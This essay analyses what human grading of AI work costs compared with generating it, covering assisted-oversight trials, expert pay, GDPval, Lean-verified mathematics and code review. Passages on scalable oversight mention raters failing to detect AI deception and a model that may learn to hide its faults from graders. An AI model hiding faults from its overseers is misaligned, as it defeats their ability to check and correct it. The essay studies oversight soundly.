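Splitting a question into smaller ones helps on some tasks. Xu and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual searches, but did not improve accuracy at detecting deception. They suspect that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about and missed whether the AI was acting deceptively. In Shi and colleagues' trial, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions on one dataset, so raters mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own.

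Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. Similarly, some of Bowman's participants had already found it useful to ask the model for individual facts first and for its view of the whole question later, so that a false answer wouldn't influence them early on.

### Combining separate judgements

A developer can avoid over-reliance altogether by collecting human and model judgements separately and then choosing between them. The accuracy of the combination is

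model's accuracy + model errors replaced by correct human answers − correct model answers replaced by human errors,

with each term as a share of all questions. In Shi and colleagues' trial, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of questions, and unaided people were right on another 12.7%. Perfect selection would therefore reach 78.0%. People added more than a second model would, because Sonnet and Gemini made more of the same mistakes. Perfect selection between those two would reach only 74.9% on the test questions, compared with at least 78.1% for either model paired with people.

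Jain and colleagues achieved some of this potential gain. They ran the fact-checking model many times on each sentence and accepted its majority verdict if more than 62% of the usable runs agreed. Otherwise, they used a majority vote of people. This sent only 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people and raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people also saw the evidence, accuracy reached 91.3%, though practice may explain part of that gain. The team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so these accuracies may be slightly too high.

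The method has worked less well elsewhere. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even when they used the test data to choose the best selection rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points worse than the better of the two sources alone.

Selection fails when the model is confidently wrong. On unsafe household tasks, a rule based on agreement missed 39 correct human answers because all of Sonnet's runs gave the same wrong answer. Sending uncertain proofs to experts has the same weakness. People must also judge at least the questions the model might get wrong, so selection saves time only if the rule can leave most of the others to the model.

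### Time and cost

The timed story questions provide the clearest evidence that a model's help can save time. At five minutes per question, a person working with the model gets at least nine right per hour. Reading a whole story takes 15 to 30 minutes, so a careful reader who answers one question per story would get two to four right. At $20 an hour, the minimum Bowman's participants earned, a correct answer costs about $2 with the model and $5 to $11 without it. However, the careful reader is more accurate and could answer several questions from one reading.

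The exam-question results include no measured times, so they don't show that the model's help saves time on oversight. Conversations with the model averaged 10.9 turns, so the 18-point gain may have taken several extra minutes per question.

Jain and colleagues measured how long raters took and found that every kind of help slowed them down. Giving raters evidence raised their accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%, so it increases the number of correct judgements per hour only if each judgement takes less than 9% longer. The team says evidence added much more time than some other kinds of help, so the number of correct judgements per hour probably fell.

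The evidence can still be useful, because getting the same accuracy from unaided people may take even longer. In an earlier round, a majority vote of about five unaided raters was right on 71.3% of the same sentences, a lower accuracy than that of one rater with evidence. Practice may explain some of the difference, but one slower rater can still take less total time than five faster ones.

By a rough calculation, correcting the model also costs about $25 in human time per net correction, excluding the cost of running the model. Raters with evidence made 14.8 judgements an hour, so six judgements on each of the 280 sentences would take about 114 hours. The vote was right on 84.5% of the sentences and the model on 60.5%, a difference of 67 sentences. Each net correction therefore took about 1.7 hours, priced here at the $15 an hour that Shi and colleagues advertised.

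Shi and colleagues found that raters often took much longer without being more accurate. In one case, three raters took 27 to 80 seconds to choose the better of two replies, and all were right. Three others, who were given Gemini's smaller questions, took 57 to 347 seconds, and all were wrong.

Comparisons of cost also need groups of the same size. Shi and colleagues nearly included older data that gave the unaided condition about seven ratings per question on one dataset, while the aided conditions had about three. The larger group's votes were more accurate, which made the help look harmful.

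### Is judging easier than doing the work?

Much of the hope for assisted grading rests on an argument by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, that evaluation is easier than generation. People can often recognise good work they couldn't produce. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving it can take an hour. If this holds generally, people can supervise systems more capable than they are.

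When work becomes too hard for people to judge directly, a model can write a critique of it, which should be easier to judge than the work itself. People can then train the critic with the help of another critic. This is the idea behind *recursive reward modelling*.

Competition proofs seem to fit the argument. Yang and colleagues timed students, who needed about six minutes to grade each proof, while contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have an average of 90 minutes to solve each problem.

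Fact-checking fits it less well, because checking a claim can take as much research as writing it correctly. Unaided raters in Jain and colleagues' first round judged about 25 sentences an hour and got a quarter of them wrong. Deception is even harder to judge. On the test questions about whether an AI's message was deceptive, Shi and colleagues' unaided raters were right 45.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The team had chosen tasks that models found difficult, so this isn't a typical rate. A grader can also miss a fault because she doesn't think to look for it. Someone who tests a program may see that it works and never check whether it leaks passwords.

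Leike's argument also compares two tasks for the same person, while a grader has to judge work by a model that may have learned to hide its faults. It then matters whether critics improve faster than the work becomes harder to criticise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but their outputs were harder to critique. It also cites experiments with four games, in which every oversight method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

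The trials can show whether help lets non-experts reach answers that experts already know, but not whether it would work on questions that no expert can answer. They also don't test Leike's claim directly. In most of them, people answered the same questions as the model, so judging and doing the work were the same task. A direct test would have the same people produce some solutions and judge others of equal difficulty, with and without a critic, and would record the time and accuracy of each.

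## Records: what grading and sampling cost

The worked examples so far have priced a two-hour grading at $200, or $100 an hour, which is close to what experts earn for this kind of work. In January 2026, Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade tasks for AI developers, said its average pay was $86 an hour (Fortune, 2026). Later that year its website gave $111, according to the Swedish news article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (Dagens PS). Mercor advertised $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. The average may have risen because Mercor was hiring more doctors, rather than because the same job paid more.

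Less specialised work pays much less. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average for all AI trainers at $31 an hour and the range at $12 to over $200. One advertisement for experts in any field, Mercor's *Expert Model Trainer*, offers $50 to $140. Advertised rates can be misleading. Dagens PS describes a company that promised data labellers at least €26 an hour, while workers in the trade reported pay as low as €3.

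A developer pays more than the grader receives. Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a Chinese report on financial documents seen by The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). At that ratio, an hour that pays the grader $111 costs the developer about $167, and a two-hour grading costs about $333.

Mercor says it pays its experts more than $4 million a day, which buys about 36,000 hours at $111 an hour. If the experts spent all of those hours grading, at two hours per attempt, they could grade about 18,000 attempts a day. Each of the small medical training runs described earlier involved scoring about 96,000 attempts, so grading a single run would take all of Mercor's experts more than five days.

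Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation in November 2026, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, has also said that laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, some developers can't get all the grading they want at the advertised rates.

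### Does human data cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that human data costs more than computing. They compared the total 2024 revenues of the main data-labelling companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the total reported computing costs of training six leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B. The revenues were about 3.1 times the computing costs.

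The two totals cover different things. Labelling revenue includes payment for work done for customers who trained none of the six models, and for work that went into experiments or later models. The computing total includes only the final training run of each model and, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge, leaves out the research before that run and the cost of building data centres.

They also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, mostly because Mercor's annualised revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million. Total spending can't have grown that much. Scale AI alone earned about $870 million in 2024, so Mercor's growth could have added only a small part of the total. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which one tiny company can dominate.

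Two case studies compare data and computing for single models:

| Model | Training examples | Computing cost | Data cost at $100 per example | Ratio | Price per example at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 | $500,000 | $14 million | 28 | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $360 | $60,000 | 167 | $0.60 |

Zhu and Kang assume that a person would charge $100 to label an example, and they note that the data would still cost more than the computing at $10. At the average trainer's pay, $3.57 buys about seven minutes of work, so their conclusion about MiniMax-M1 would hold if labeling an example took longer than that. But they don't show that the developers paid people to label these examples, and collecting existing problems with known answers costs far less.

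More recent accounts show how much it matters which computing costs are counted. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it ($560 million) from companies that build AI models. In the same six months, Anthropic alone spent at least an estimated $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Mercor has several large competitors, but together they would have to sell Anthropic an enormous amount to match that spending.

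OpenAI's forecasts support the same conclusion. The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions a forecast of $500 million in one year for acquiring training data. If both figures refer to 2026, OpenAI expected to spend 64 times as much on computing as on data. Human data may therefore have cost more than the final runs of some 2024 models but far less than all the computing a laboratory uses.

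Some people expect the gap to close. In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue forecasts more than $100 billion a year in data spending by 2030, although that includes licences for private datasets as well as expert work. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) instead makes a claim about what developers ought to pay for the human writing that models are trained on.

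Zhu and Kang conclude that human data will be the bottleneck for AI progress if these trends continue, but spending totals alone can't establish that. A developer may spend little on grading because it needs little, or because it can't find enough qualified graders. To tell which, one would have to compare how much faster a model improves with an extra million dollars of grading and with an extra million dollars of computing, which the totals don't show.

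### An hour or two per judgement

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) recorded how long experts take to grade ordinary professional work. The OpenAI benchmark has tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal memo or a spreadsheet. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared work by models with work by another professional, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

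The study tested seven models, with three attempts at each task and three graders for each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person. An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average. Later ones were presumably quicker, because the expert already knew the instructions and reference files.

The team priced those 109 minutes at $86, using median US wages for each occupation. They acknowledge this is probably too low for such experienced people. At Mercor's average of $111 an hour, the same grading would cost about $202.

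Even after this much work, two experts agreed only 71% of the time, counting a disagreement between a tie and a win as half an agreement. The team's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. If every comparison has one right verdict, there are no ties and graders make independent mistakes, these rates mean that each expert is right about 82% of the time and the automated grader about 74%. The automated grader would then make nearly 50% more mistakes than an expert.

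Under the same assumptions, a majority of three experts would be right about 92% of the time, for three times the price. Some of the disagreement is probably about taste, though, since the experts also judged style and layout. More graders would measure the average taste more precisely but wouldn't make anyone's verdict more correct. The automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed less with people about work from the stronger OpenAI models. The team excluded 12 tasks that the automated grader couldn't grade reliably.

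The benchmark also shows how grading can use up the savings from cheap attempts. An expert needed about $361 of time to do one of these tasks. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper, which implies about $0.76 per attempt. Its work beat the professional's 39% of the time. If an expert reviews one attempt after another until one is good enough, the expected cost is

($0.76 + $86)/0.39 = $222.

The saving falls from a factor of 474 to 1.6, and only about $2 of the $222 goes to the model. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, reviewing attempts would cost almost twice as much as having the expert do the task from the start. These estimates assume every review takes the same amount of time, though an expert who has already rejected one attempt would probably read the next one faster. They also leave out the cost of serious mistakes the reviewer misses.

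### Why parallel attempts are cheap to run

A model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each one. When the chip works on a single attempt, much of its arithmetic capacity sits idle during this reading. When it works on a batch of attempts, it can use each reading for all of them. Attempts at the same task also share a prompt, which the system can process once and then reuse the result. Providers often charge less for batches that don't need immediate results, commonly about half the normal price for results within a day.

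Suppose a prompt has 50,000 tokens and the model writes 20,000 tokens per attempt. At $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, one attempt costs $0.30. A hundred separate attempts cost $30. If the developer pays for the prompt only once, the total falls to $20.10, and a half-price batch brings that down to $10.05.

A thousand attempts on the same terms cost about $100, ten times as much as a hundred. Each attempt requires generating another 20,000 tokens and takes up its own memory while it runs. Once a batch is large enough to use the chip fully, further attempts need more time or more chips. Running them in parallel produces the answers sooner, but the total cost still grows with the number of attempts.

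The discounts matter less for agents that work for hours. These agents share their first instructions but little after that, because each reads different files and gets different results from its tools. A service that may take a day to reply is also a poor fit for an agent that calls tools repeatedly.

### Cheaper performance, dearer frontier models

Gundlach and colleagues found in November 2025 that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while running benchmarks on frontier models becomes more expensive. The price can fall because a newer, smaller model often matches last year's best one, and benchmarking can still become more expensive because the new best model may be larger or write much more before it answers.

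Recent prices have also moved in both directions. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs about twice as much per token as its GPT-5.6 Sol.

For work that an older model could already do, grading becomes a larger share of the total cost as the price of an attempt falls. If an attempt drops from $1 to between $0.10 and $0.20 in a year and a grading stays at $200, a grading goes from 200 times the price of an attempt to between 1,000 and 2,000 times that price.

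On harder work, a low price per attempt doesn't help if the cheaper model never succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open mathematical conjectures, mostly posed by Paul Erdős. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none, while GPT-6 Astra, at twice the price, resolved two.

### When the attempts cost more than the checking

Each attempt in that benchmark was limited to $300 and 72 hours. The model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, so a program rather than a person checked the result. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a resolved conjecture costs about $10,000.

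The real bill for GPT-6 Astra was higher because OpenAI hadn't yet published its prices, so the software that enforced the limit used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Attempts that appeared to reach $300 actually cost $545 to $572. The paper gives roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, which matches 68 attempts at $300, but at the actual prices the run must have cost about $37,000. The team corrected the score by excluding a third conjecture, which the model had disproved for $405. This correction can't show how the model would have worked with accurate information about its budget.

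The team then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it resolved five conjectures for over $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture. It resolved one conjecture in all six attempts, at between $47 and $271 each, and another in all four. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the money was spent on failed attempts.

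The six successful attempts on one conjecture also show roughly how much it costs to get an answer faster. On average, a single attempt took about 11 hours and cost $159. If a developer had started all six at once and stopped when the first succeeded, they would have had the answer after five hours. Assuming that each attempt's costs accrued at a steady rate, the search would have cost about $430. A developer can stop that promptly only because Lean checks a proof as soon as the model submits it.

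Human grading could easily cost more than the attempt itself. At $111 an hour, that happens with a $300 attempt if grading takes more than 2.7 hours. A referee report that takes eight hours would cost $888, nearly three times as much as the attempt. In First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, thirty mathematicians refereed 39 submissions from AI systems, with two or three referees for each. That required 78 to 117 reports, and the project has to repeat the effort for every new system.

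Lean also doesn't remove all the human work. Bloom chose the problems and checked the 18 formal statements the team had generated itself, because a proof of the wrong statement would be useless. The proofs Lean accepted are correct, but mathematicians still have to work out which ideas in them are new.

### When the cheap judge is a poor one

Lean is a rare case of a check that is both easy to run and reliable. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) had to use a much weaker check. Its benchmark gives a model a planning problem in words, such as how to schedule production, along with tables of data. The model has to turn these into a formal optimisation problem that a program can solve.

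Each problem comes in nine versions, and grading requires someone who knows the modelling language. The team considered full human evaluation far too expensive. If all 1,126 source problems appear in every version, each system produces over 10,000 answers. At an assumed ten minutes per answer and $111 an hour, grading one system would cost about $187,000.

Instead, the team used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to score each answer from 0 to 10 against a reference solution. To test the model's scoring, they graded 108 answers by hand. The rank correlation between the model's scores and theirs was 0.39, where 1 means that both put the answers in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The ordinary correlation was 0.30.

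A judge this weak saves almost no human grading. A correlation of 0.30 makes 108 human gradings about as informative as 119, by the formula for combining a judge's scores with a human sample. All 108 answers came from Claude Opus 4.6 and may have been fairly similar, so the judge may do better when it compares models of very different quality. A stronger judge might also do better.

The benchmark also has an automatic check that runs each answer and compares the result with the known optimum. This check is more reliable than the judge for the final number, but it gives no credit for a nearly correct model that fails to run, and a wrong model can still produce a number close to the right one. The team recommends using the judge's scores only alongside such checks.

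### Attempts and gradings side by side

The table compares the price of one attempt with the price of one human grading, except in the last row, where Lean does the checking. For the competition proofs, the grading time is the six minutes per proof that Yang and colleagues measured, and the price of an attempt is for 20,000 tokens at the $10 per million assumed above. *ProofCouncil* reported its spending on open problems but not a grading time, so the two hours of grading are an assumption.

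| Task | One attempt | One grading | Grading cost ÷ attempt cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional task in *GDPval*, at median wages | $0.76 (calculated from measured costs) | $86 (measured time, official wage data) | 113 |
| The same task, at Mercor's average pay | $0.76 (calculated from measured costs) | $202 (measured time, assumed $111 an hour) | 265 |
| Competition proof | $0.20 (assumed) | $3.10 (measured time, assumed $31 an hour) | 16 |
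| Open problem in *ProofCouncil* | over $200 (reported) | $222 (assumed two hours at $111) | at most 1.1 |
| Erdős conjecture, if a mathematician checked it | $300 (budget limit) | $888 (assumed eight hours at $111) | 3 |
| Erdős conjecture, checked by Lean | $300 (budget limit) | no grader's time | close to 0 |

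## Records: finished work waiting for reviewers

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence so far that finished work can pile up faster than experts review it. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) collected all 32,944 mathematics preprints posted to the field's main online repository between 1 March and 20 August 2026. The share whose authors disclosed a substantive use of AI, such as constructing part of a proof, rose from 1.39% in March to 14.09% in August.

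Those papers mention 717 named open problems, and their authors claim to have fully resolved 510 of them. Jin and colleagues extracted these claims with a language model and didn't check the mathematics. The total number of preprints also rose, from about 170 a day in March to 224 a day in August, though part of that rise may be seasonal. These figures measure how fast work arrives, not how long it waits for a referee, so the evidence about review has to come from individual cases.

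### From 700 open problems to four new answers

Aletheia is a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tried it on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. The agent screened its own solutions, and human experts graded those that passed.

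| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Solutions that passed the model's own screening | 212 | 30% |
| Solutions that experts could clearly grade | 200 | 94% |
| Correct solutions | 63 | 32% |
| Correct solutions to the intended problem | 13 | 21% |
| New solutions | 4 | 31% |

Accounts differ on the last number. The paper's abstract reports five new solutions, but the individual cases add up to four, with two problems solved completely and one part solved in each of two others. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, also gives four. The other nine problems already had solutions in the literature, which the model either found or worked out again. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult.

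The screening spared the experts 488 gradings, but they still had to grade 53 solutions for each new one. At the two hours per grading assumed earlier, that would be 106 hours of expert time. The screening may also have rejected good solutions, but the experts graded only those that passed, so we don't know how many.

Even among the 63 correct solutions, 50 were useless because they didn't answer the question Erdős had meant. Problem 75, which asks whether a certain kind of infinite graph exists, is an example. Aletheia correctly solved the problem as the database stated it. The database had copied the wording accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had misstated the problem there, and the team learned this only by consulting outside experts.

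The experts also had to decide which mistakes to forgive. In its solution to problem 652, Aletheia cited a theorem from a 1992 paper that the team couldn't find, and got the exponents wrong. The team found a similar theorem in a 1998 paper, and the argument worked once they corrected the exponents. A program checking the original text line by line would have rejected it.

Even when a proof is correct and proves the right statement, someone must search for earlier proofs. Another of the team's models proved a stronger version of problem 75 using essentially the same argument as a 1982 paper. The team had trouble telling from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or copied it.

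### Questions with private answers

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), the refereeing project mentioned earlier, avoids some of this work by choosing its questions differently. In February 2026, its eleven mathematicians released ten questions that had come up in their own research. They knew the answers but hadn't made them public, and they kept them encrypted while others tried the questions. They could therefore say exactly what each question meant, and a model couldn't look up a published proof.

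The organisers gave the community a week to attempt the questions and then released their own solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that they didn't grade anyone else's, so other people had to. Liu reports that expert reviewers judged an OpenAI model's solutions correct on about five of the ten questions, and that a majority of assessors accepted Aletheia's solutions to six. The difference between five and six means little because no common panel graded both sets.

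The organisers graded the second batch themselves. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes how they tested four AI systems under controlled conditions and had experts referee the solutions for correctness and exposition. According to Jin and colleagues, the systems together produced passing solutions to seven of the ten problems. This is much better evidence than the February counts, but judging ten problems took thirty referees. Hindustan Times' *We taught machines to generate answers* points out that the project also depends on unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI.

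### A 125-page disproof and a 216-character one

Two famous results from 2026 put very different demands on reviewers. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture that among n points in the plane, at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs are exactly one unit apart. Under this bound, the number of pairs would grow barely faster than n. The model's output was about 125 pages long, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that summer, said he would have had a headache by page 12. Nine outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a nineteen-page companion paper to explain it.

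In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The counterexample is a 216-character polynomial map, a rule that turns three numbers into three others using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture implies that such a map always gives different outputs for different inputs if the determinant of its matrix of derivatives is a nonzero constant.

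A reader can check the counterexample by hand within a day. The reader computes nine derivatives and one determinant, then substitutes two inputs to confirm that they give the same output. The counterexample settles the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but Liu notes that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

The disproofs differ in length because the conjectures make different kinds of claims. One map that violates the Jacobian conjecture is enough to refute it. Erdős's conjecture is about what happens as n grows without limit, so a disproof has to cover infinitely many arrangements of points. A hard problem can therefore have an answer that is easy to check, but developers can't count on hard problems having answers as short as Alpöge's.

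The companion paper also saves time for everyone who reads it instead of the original. If a page takes half an hour to read, each reader saves 53 hours. If the nine mathematicians spent 60 hours each, about ten readers would together save as much time as the mathematicians spent. Erdős's conjecture easily attracts that many readers, but for a result that interests only three specialists, a companion paper would take more time than it saves, so they would have to work through the original themselves.

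### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and selected the results it considered significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On average, each result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning.

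If two referees spent eight hours on each manuscript, reviewing them all would take about 11,600 hours. That is nearly six years of work for one person but about a week each for 300 mathematicians, so the profession could probably cope with one such release. Finding the right 300 is harder. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a computer-checked formal proof. Another mathematician found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

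Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company says it found the problems in an internal audit. Since one mistake can invalidate several papers, reviewers would do well to start with the results that support the most others.

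Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, and the true share with errors is probably much higher. Liu describes OSVerify, an agent system in which one model proposes possible errors in a proof and another tests whether they are real. It reported mistakes in all 11 OpenAI manuscripts Liu lists. Liu presents OSVerify as one of his group's systems and chose which results to show, and a "mistake" can be anything from a wrong constant to a fatal gap. But if even half of the reports are right, the manuscripts needed far more checking than they received.

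According to the same notes, three ordinary model judges (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and an agent based on GPT-6 Astra) reviewed a number theory paper for twelve rounds without finding an error, and OSVerify then found one. The proof judges described earlier, which were trained on competition problems, might do no better on research papers this specialised.

In the days after the release, mathematicians disagreed about its quality. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, while Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the ones he had read cited other people's work better. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's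 latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

In October, a company representative said that about half of the results came out without full verification. At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. The two figures may measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether checking had progressed. Neither measures how many manuscripts an independent mathematician has read in full.

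The release is also hard to interpret because OpenAI chose what to publish. If each family solved one problem, the release covers about 9% of the 4,000 problems. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the rest the model got wrong and how many it solved in ways the company found uninteresting. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, which would help reviewers because a surprising proof deserves much more suspicion if the model usually fails on similar problems. The unit-distance and Jacobian results are hard to interpret for the same reason, since companies announce spectacular proofs but rarely mention searches that found nothing.

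### What a Lean proof settles

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have roughly halved the initial release and spared readers from having to look for logical errors. It would also have held back some correct results until somebody formalised them.

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) write in *From Solvers to Research* that a Lean proof leaves people to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, whether the result is new, and how the proof was obtained.

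Liu recounts how all of these questions caused trouble in 2026. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, along with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Critics disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal one. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved several Erdős problems with Lean proofs, but one of the problems turned out to be a question from a 2012 selection test for the Chinese Olympiad team. When OpenAI released ten results in August, each with a Lean certificate, researchers in the field suggested that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

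Formal proof can still remove a great deal of reading. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He released about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof a day later. They ran several independent checkers so that a bug in one couldn't let a false proof through. The code depends directly only on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so the people checking the statement could rely on definitions that others already used.

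The proof would be too long for anyone to check by hand if it were printed out, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. To check correctness alone, people had to examine the statement and the checking process, which took a day. This case is the best evidence that producing more mathematics doesn't always require more graders.

Formalising a proof used to take experts months or years, and models have made this much faster too. For the September Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI says its model spent 88 hours finding the solution and 17 hours on formalisation and verification, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. If that ratio is typical, a developer could formalise most of what its models prove. But 58% of OpenAI's main results still lacked a Lean proof at the end of November, so formalisation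 is probably not yet this easy everywhere.

### Proof indigestion

The Riemann proof also shows how much work can remain once nobody doubts that a result is correct. Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all of its arguments, and other mathematicians are trying to extract explanations short enough to read. Before paying its $1 million prize for a solution, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

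Tao described this problem at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. In his account, somebody generates, verifies, explains and publishes a proof, and then mathematicians *canonicalise* it, which means they connect the result to what they already know, argue about it and teach it until it becomes part of the subject. Tao considers canonicalisation the most valuable stage and the one that AI tools can speed up least. He calls the resulting backlog "proof indigestion".

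Faster checking wouldn't clear the backlog of verified theorems that experts haven't yet explained. Suppose models prove 100 theorems a month, checkers verify 50 of them, and experts have time to explain five. The backlog grows by 45 a month. If checking becomes twice as fast, it grows by 95 a month, because experts still have time to explain only five.

Models might also learn to write the explanations. OpenAI says its future releases will have better explanations and show more clearly which results depend on which. But there is no automatic check for clarity, so training a model to write good explanations requires graders who understand the subject. The scarce experts would then grade explanations instead of proofs, which is a better use of their time. Their grading may even be enough, since a model that learned to explain one area well might do so in others.

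Perhaps many theorems don't need to be digested. An engineer can use a formula without following its derivation, and a mathematician could build on a Lean-verified lemma that no one has explained. Tao's argument is strongest for results whose value lies in the method, such as the unit-distance disproof. Many mathematicians thought its method novel enough for a top journal, so a reader who knows only that the conjecture is false has missed most of the benefit.

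### More code, but not many more releases

Software developers have reviewed each other's work for decades, and their tools record every step. A developer submits a proposed change, called a *pull request*, and a colleague usually reviews it before *merging* it into the main program. If a merged change causes trouble, the team can undo it, or *revert* it.

A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that pull requests from 802 developers rose to 2.09 times the baseline. The share merged stayed flat, as did the share later reverted. Reviewers therefore approved about twice as many changes as before, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that review had become a fixed limit on output.

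They may have managed this by reading less carefully. If total review time stayed the same, each pull request got 48% as much time, or about 14 minutes instead of 30. The flat revert rate is somewhat reassuring, but teams revert only the faults they notice. A constant rate also means about twice as many reverts. A team that used to merge 80 changes a month and revert two would now merge 167 and revert about four. Teams may also have added reviewers or used models to help, and we can't tell from merge rates which of these explanations is right.

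Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at a later stage, when new versions of a program are released to users. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Taken at face value, the largest increase would mean more than twice as much coding activity per release.

Finished changes waiting for approval could explain this gap, but so could other things. Many teams release on a fixed schedule, so extra work makes each release larger instead of more frequent. Some of the activity may be code that developers try once and throw away, which has become much easier to produce. Deciding what to build still takes time, and a program may already have all the features its users want. The flat downloads support this last explanation, because a shortage of reviewers wouldn't by itself stop people from downloading the extra versions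 that did come out.

Activity can also be a poor guide to progress. In an earlier METR experiment, 16 expert developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The Hindustan Times article on verification attributes the slowdown to the time they spent checking and correcting the code. The experiment used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but developers could still overestimate their speed.

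Measuring how much of the gap comes from review would require giving extra reviewers to a random half of similar teams and comparing their releases with the other half's. Records of ordinary work have no such control group. Likewise, nobody knows how many of OpenAI's mathematical results would have been accepted or rejected by now if twice as many specialists had been available. For software, timestamps would provide an easier but partial test. If most finished changes wait an hour for a reviewer and then three weeks for the next release, more reviewers won't help much.

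### AI research with and without a score

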